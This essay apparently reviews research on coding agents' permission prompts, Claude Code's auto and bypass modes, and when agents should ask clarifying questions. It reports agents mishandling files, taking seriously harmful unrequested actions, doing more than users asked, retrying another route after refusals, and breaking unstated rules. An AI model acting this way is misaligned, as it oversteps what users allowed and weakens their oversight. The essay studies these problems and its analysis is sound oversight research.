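Users can also combine a broad permission rule with careful restrictions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prints the settings its researchers used, which permit every Bash command but block web access, forbid the agent to read files that usually hold passwords and keys, and run commands in a sandbox that limits what they can reach. The web ban makes sense for a study in which an agent might otherwise look up published results. These settings are in effect an "all but" waiver, and a reader can learn about the project from the exceptions. Anthropic's count of users who allow everything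 does not reflect such exceptions.

The same settings text appears in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). Researchers with similar needs can sensibly share such a file. Someone who copied it for another kind of project would also copy the web ban, and a reader could no longer tell whether that person meant to ban web access.

Evidence from outside Anthropic points the same way, though it doesn't provide comparable rates. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that gaps in users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt didn't include enough information for users to judge the action. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` shows a command that looks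 routine but not what the script will do. People file reports when something goes wrong, so the sample can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

### Why users contest plans

Users can also have Claude Code propose a plan before it changes anything. They rejected 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. The same people presumably reviewed many plans and many commands, so the difference is hard to attribute to laziness.

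Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests one reason. It used AI classifiers to sort the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent has little to say about a particular command, but knows whether the plan is the one they wanted.

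The form of the prompt matters too. A user who turns down a plan can tell Claude what to change, or open the plan in an editor and rewrite it, so some of the 39% are revisions, closer to a lawyer returning a marked-up draft than to a refusal. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one, which probably makes them more attentive than average.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed how agents ask for approval and found that the most informative displays, such as plans and previews of file changes, go with the rarest kinds of request. Most prompts in daily use are about single commands.

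### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Users also interrupted more often as they gained experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the work done between one user message and the next.

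Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If that's right, a user who opts out of all permission prompts may still be supervising closely.

There are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the old default pushed beginners towards approving each step. The users in this analysis had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way had probably left long before. The study also charts the two trends separately, so it can't show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt.

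*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on software practitioners' own accounts, concludes that repeated approval may come less from trust than from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

Interruptions give the agent information that approvals don't. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because their requirements had changed in 5%, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. These figures are rough because Claude classified the reasons.

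The February study also helps explain why the opt-outs were so broad. Of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, which other businesses use to access its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Prompting for nearly every command therefore mostly means prompting for things the user could undo. Claude Code already exempted some harmless commands, such as listing files, but its prompts otherwise made little distinction by risk, and many users responded with rules that ignored risk entirely. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings when it can't.

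### The default changes

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative to permission prompts in March 2026 and made it generally available in July. An automated reviewer takes the user's place, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. It has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except for organisations using Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

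Anthropic supported the change with a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

If ordinary users were like the testers, their approval would be very weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of all commands and, on the trial's figures, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved command is dangerous would then be about 0.089%, compared with 0.1% for all commands.

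The testers weren't working on their own projects, and no dangerous command could run, so people whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. The trial is better evidence that attention fades, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Boredom probably affects people with something at stake too, though perhaps more slowly.

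Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, whose decision they support. The company benefits when customers leave its agents running for hours, which it says auto mode makes more practical. Outside researchers have found the same fatigue, but only Anthropic can check the 97% figure or the share of users with broad rules.

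### Only specific opt-outs count

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary commands, including `Bash(*)` and similarly broad rules for Python. Obeying a rule that permits every command would leave auto mode's review with nothing to check. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force. The settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

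In Ayres's terms, Claude Code's rule is an altering rule that accepts only specific opt-outs. Delaware's statute on corporate opportunities seems to require the same specificity, but the state's courts have barely tested it, whereas Claude Code applies its rule every time. Claude Code also sets the broad permission rule aside completely instead of narrowing it to a reasonable scope, which should encourage careful drafting.

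The encouragement is weak because a user who loses a broad rule loses little. The commands it covered go to the automatic review, which lets routine work through. Few people will spend an afternoon writing narrow rules to avoid a check they hardly notice. Garner Health, one of the companies Anthropic cites, moved all 550 of its employees to auto mode and no longer depends on command lists compiled by hand. That saves work, but those lists also recorded what the company considered safe.

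Permission given in conversation has to be specific as well. If auto mode has blocked a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the code, telling Claude "you can force-push" won't clear the block. The user has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite, and the approval normally covers only that action. Restrictions don't need the same detail, so "don't push" is enough.

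The new default also changes who has to write rules. Under the old one, people who wanted to work faster wrote them. Now anyone who wants Claude Code to stop before a certain command while staying in auto mode has to write an "ask" rule. Such a rule could be quite revealing, since a team that wants a prompt before every push and nothing else has shown where it expects mistakes to do harm. A user who wants to approve everything can still switch to manual mode with a keystroke, which reveals much less. Anthropic hasn't said how many people do either.

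Users can still give a blanket waiver by using bypass mode. Auto mode sets aside a rule permitting everything, but it never takes effect in a session that starts in bypass mode. People who had already made bypass their default keep it, although Claude Code shows those on the individual and Team plans a one-time offer to switch. The change may therefore have the least effect on the users who opted out most completely.

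Anthropic lets a project's settings file apply allow-rules to everyone who works on the project, but doesn't let it start their sessions in bypass mode. Each person has to choose that mode in their own settings or at launch, so nobody waives the permission prompts just by downloading someone else's code.

Standing permissions can also outlive the reasons for them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who analyzed 21 proposed permission systems and 5 commercial agents and found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A rule that someone saved for a toy project still applies after the project has customers.

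Claude Code comes closest to a textbook penalty default when nobody is there to answer its prompts. If a script starts the program without choosing a mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has approved it in some other way, for instance with an allow-rule. As with an order for goods that omits the quantity, an operator who specifies nothing gets close to nothing, and can fix this by writing down what it wants. A mode called "dontAsk" refuses every action that would otherwise have needed a prompt. An operator can therefore rule out interruptions without also authorising the agent to go ahead, an option that OpenAI's persistence block for GPT-5 didn't offer.

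### Approving a command and answering a question

Approving an action in a permission prompt allows it to happen, but doesn't tell the agent what the user wants, as answering a clarifying question would. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a login page and the agent decides to rewrite the whole account system. The user could approve every edit and test, all of them harmless, without ever saying whether they wanted the rewrite. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had asked.

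Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee in that study turned down several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The refusals had stopped commands without telling the agent why.

In Anthropic's February study, 11% of the stops Claude Code made on its own were to get approval or confirmation, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The 97% approval rate does not cover any of these exchanges. Plans are the closest thing to a question about intent that Anthropic has counted, and users often pushed back on them.

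Even so, the new default affects both kinds of pause. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request or a saved set of instructions relies on them. The August announcement argued that auto mode judges dangerous commands better than a tired user does, but it gave no evidence on whether users wanted fewer clarifying questions.

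## Experiments on agents that cannot or may not ask

Whether an operator is right to forbid clarifying questions depends on the cost of answering them and the cost of a wrong guess. Suppose an operator gives an agent 100 tasks, each with a gap in its instructions. Answering a question costs the operator $2 and fills the gap. An agent that guesses instead is wrong one time in five. A wrong guess costs $5 in 95 of the tasks and $500 in the other five.

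| Rule | Cost with 5 high-stakes tasks | Cost if all 100 tasks are low-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 200 | 200 |
| Never ask | 595 | 100 |
| Ask only about high-stakes tasks | 105 | 100 |

A guess on a low-stakes task loses 1 on average (a fifth of 5), a guess on a high-stakes task loses 100, and a question loses 2. Never asking therefore loses 95 on the 95 low-stakes tasks and 500 on the 5 high-stakes ones. Asking only about the high-stakes tasks reduces the 500 to 10. If all 100 tasks are low-stakes, never asking is the right rule, and copying standard wording does the operator no harm.

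Two high-stakes tasks among the 100 are enough to change this. With one, never asking costs 199 and always asking costs 200. With two, never asking costs 298. An operator who tries the ban on 100 tasks may not find this out, though, because the agent has about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of guessing right on all five high-stakes tasks.

Asking only about high-stakes tasks works if the agent can recognise them or the operator has listed them. Each high-stakes task the agent misses adds 98 to the total cost, and each needless question about a small task adds 1. If it recognises only three of the five high-stakes tasks, the total is 301, which is worse than always asking. If it recognises all five but also asks about 50 small tasks, the total is 155.

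### Taking away the chance to ask

Much of the recent work builds on *Ambig-SWE* (2025), in which Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and co-authors removed information from software bug reports and let coding agents question a simulation of the person who filed each report. The later studies use newer models and larger tasks.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds tests for coding agents from 100 real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Some of the researchers work at Upwork. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a second model, which plays the client and answers from the full requirements. Once the agent stops asking, it has to build the software without further help, and it passes only if the result meets every acceptance test. The researchers ran two of their nine models under three conditions.

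| Model | No contact with the client | Questions allowed before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two thirds of the performance the models lost because information was missing. All nine models could ask questions in the main test, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

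These are large effects, but the design favours asking. The agent often has to learn from the client how to set up the software for the tests, so an agent that can't ask may fail a job it has otherwise done well. The simulated client is always available, another model checks its replies for accuracy, and the agent can ask any number of questions without penalty. A real client might take a day to answer, or might not know the answer.

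Even with such a client, agents across the nine models later misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

### Questions nobody answers

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could ask questions but never got a reply. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one with complete instructions and six that left out or were ambiguous about the goal, the context or the constraints. For example, one task was to count the lines in a file, and a vaguer version was only to give a suitable summary. They did 20,160 runs, covering every version with five models in four harnesses (a harness is the program that gives a model its information and carries out its actions).

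They also estimated how much the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the user's answer would have supplied all the missing information.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished without breaking a rule | The same, if users had answered (estimate) |
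|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, because an agent with no goal is often stuck and reports it. They would have helped much less when the goal was ambiguous, because the agent could choose one reading and continue.

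Missing constraints matter most in judging the harm of a ban on clarifying questions. Agents that were not told which actions were off limits finished as many tasks as usual but broke a rule every time. Huang and colleagues report that agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear, so forbidding such questions would change little. The operator also feels no delay and has no reason to write the rule down, so the pressure that makes a penalty default work is missing where a mistake could do harm.

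The zero is partly a result of scoring agents against restrictions that nothing in the task hints at, which they can't be expected to ask about. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because the agent sees a hint, but even there the estimated gain was only about three percentage points.

### When an answer still helps

An operator might forbid questions because they interrupt long tasks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in such a task. They took 84 incomplete tasks from three existing tests, prevented the agents from asking questions, and inserted the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They used four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

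| When the information arrived | Missing goal, short tool tasks | Missing input, short tool tasks | Missing goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the short tool tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it after 70% of the work was no better than never learning it. Learning missing inputs, such as which data source to use, mattered less, and its value fell more slowly with delay, perhaps because agents can find some inputs by searching for them.

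The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that an answer that arrives past the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The code-repair results contradict this, since even the latest answers were better than no answer. Some groups are also small (18 cases for goals in the tool tasks), which probably explains why the code-repair figures vary erratically. In the third test, a simulated office, the agents failed so often even with full information that timing made no clear difference.

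These results suggest that, instead of banning questions, operators could with little inconvenience let the agent ask them only before it starts work. The person who launches a job is usually still there for the first few minutes. Real clients also tend to supply missing information early. In the Upwork conversations that Li, Wang and colleagues analysed, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

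Models left to decide when to ask do so too late, if they ask at all. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in the simulated office with the question tool switched on, 100 for each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### How readily models ask

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) knew of no established test for whether models ask clarifying questions when they included it in *HumanAgencyBench* as one of six behaviours that help people stay in control of their decisions. They gave 25 models simulated requests that lacked crucial information, and another model marked each reply out of ten, deducting four points if the questions didn't target the most important gap. Support for human control across the six behaviours was low to moderate and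 varied a great deal between developers.

Chat requests are a mild test because a wrong guess only produces a poor answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for running and maintaining software systems, where a wrong guess can change the wrong machine. Claude Haiku asked the user in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode, a rival harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and went ahead with some action in 83%.

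Agents in that study asked more often as the target of the action became less clear. But as the researchers made the purpose of the request vaguer, the rate at which Haiku asked in Claude Code rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% for the vaguest requests.

Some newer models ask questions even when nobody has removed anything from the task. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran ordinary coding tasks in a mode where the agent gets one turn and nobody can reply. Claude Opus 4.7 returned a question instead of code in 38 of 150 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced code in all of its 1,350 runs. McMillan had to use a newer version of Claude Code for Opus 4.7, with extended reasoning switched on by default, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

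| Study | Agent | Share of runs with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Gulati and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 52% |
| Gulati and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% |
| Gulati and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| *Coding Agents Are Guessing* | Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 44.5% |
| *Coding Agents Are Guessing* | DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% |
| McMillan | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 25.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Five models in the NullClaw harness | 26.6% |
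| Huang and colleagues | The same models in three other harnesses | 8.5% to 10.7% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but an operator can't assume that a model will ask or that it won't. The studies disagree about why the rates vary. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* treats asking as mainly a property of the model, although one small OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode. Huang and colleagues found more variation between harnesses than between models, mostly because of NullClaw. Either way, the same sentence about asking questions will have different effects in different products.

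### What a sentence in the prompt changes

Prompt wording strongly affects how often a model asks questions, but it doesn't seem to teach the model which questions matter. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents either a permissive or a conservative instruction about asking. With the permissive instruction, agents often asked about both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. The conservative instruction sharply reduced needless questions, but it often suppressed necessary ones too, especially when the agent didn't know what to optimise. The agents then silently chose a common interpretation and proceeded.

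Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measured the same problem in a smaller and older model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They gave it 1,952 questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, for instance because the table covered two years and the question didn't say which. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one.

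| Method | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Training on when and how to ask | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model did best with the prompt that let it choose whether to ask for clarification, worse when told never to ask, and worst when told always to ask. But when it could choose, it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its choices can't explain the improvement. The prompt that let it choose also told it to reason in steps, which probably helped with the arithmetic. Only training made the model ask mainly when it should.

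*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compared similar prompts in a dialogue task where the model has to work out which item a person means. Asking one question every time raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over answering directly, but 617 of the questions were unnecessary. A prompt to ask only when unsure produced no unnecessary questions, but the model failed to ask in 39% of the ambiguous cases. In the worked example, an agent that misses two in five high-stakes tasks costs more than one that always asks.

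An operator can also reduce questions by supplying information. In McMillan's tests, Opus 4.7 failed to produce code in 20 of 50 runs when the project had no file of standing instructions, and in 18 of 100 when it had one. This is only weak evidence because McMillan designed the files to test something else, but penalty defaults are meant to encourage this kind of disclosure.

### Useless questions

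The best reason for banning clarifying questions is that many of them are needless. In *Ambig-DS*, most of the needless questions were about style, information already in the prompt or data, or advice outside the task.

Bad questions also take time without improving the work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) attached a small question-asking model to agents that handle simulated shop and airline customers. Before training, the small model asked 4.2 times per task, and the agents' success rate was 14.9%, compared with 15.4% without it. After the researchers trained it to ask questions whose answers made the customer's real goal easier to predict, it asked 1.3 times per task and the success rate rose to 17.8%.

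Another version was trained to ask questions that a separate model rated highly. It asked 2.9 times per task and its success rate fell to 13.2%, so questions that look good may not be useful. The differences are small and the airline test had only 50 tasks. A larger model might also have asked better questions without training.

A good question is useless if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 incomplete software tasks and distinguished the value of the missing information from the user's ability to supply it. A shop manager can tell an agent which orders qualify for a refund, but probably not which database table holds them. Sturgeon and colleagues add that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer an answer based on reasonable assumptions to a delay.

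The worked example assumed that every answer fills the gap. If only one in three did, always asking would cost 597 (200 for the questions and two thirds of 595 for the remaining mistakes), about the same as never asking. Asking only about the five high-stakes tasks would cost 438, which is still the cheapest rule.

Needless questions can also delay useful ones when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a supervisor who answers the most important waiting question first. One rule it compares requires each agent to finish what it can do alone and search once for the answer before asking. This would prevent some questions whose answers are already in the files, without banning questions altogether.

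When nobody is there to answer, an agent that asks a question loses the whole run. An operator with McMillan's setup would have lost a quarter of its Opus 4.7 runs this way (38 runs, 36 of them on two of the five tasks). It would therefore have good reason to write "do not ask", or at least to tell the agent that nobody can reply.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare a blanket ban on questions with a rule tailored to the operator's business. *SWE-Clar* removes the client and doesn't vary the instruction. *Ambig-DS* varies the instruction but applies each version to all tasks alike. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), by Berant and colleagues, comes closer by training a model to weigh accuracy against the number of questions it asks, with an adjustable penalty per question. A ban amounts to an infinite penalty, but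 a penalty per question doesn't account for a mistaken refund doing more harm than a mistaken greeting.

A useful test would use a few hundred tasks for one invented business, such as an online shop. Half the tasks would be complete and half would be missing information, with a known loss for each wrong guess. Each agent would work through them under four prompts.

| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| No instruction about questions | – |
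| Blanket ban | Never ask; make a reasonable assumption and proceed |
| General rule | Ask only if the answer would materially change the result |
| Tailored rule | Ask before refunds over $50 and address changes, otherwise proceed |

Someone who knows the business but hasn't seen the tasks would have to write the tailored rule, or it might give away the answers. The simulated user should answer only what the agent asks, take some time to reply, and sometimes not know the answer. The score would add up the losses from wrong guesses, the cost of each question and the time spent writing the prompt. Researchers could also count the agents that keep asking after they have everything they need, as *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) does with its redundant questioning rate.

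High-stakes tasks would need to be far more common in the test than in the business. If five in every 100 tasks were high-stakes, the ban would produce about one expensive mistake per 100 tasks, too few to separate its effect from chance. If 50 were, it would produce about ten, and the researchers could then weight the results back to a realistic mix. They would need to test several models and harnesses, since both affect how often agents ask. Halfway through, they could give the agent a new power, such as issuing payments, without changing the prompt, to see how well each instruction works when it is out of date.

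If the tailored rule saved no more than the ban, because agents ignored it or asked useless questions anyway, operators would be right to copy the standard line. If the general rule did as well as the tailored one, operators could all use it without harm. If the tailored rule clearly did better than both, the difference would measure what an operator loses by not writing one.
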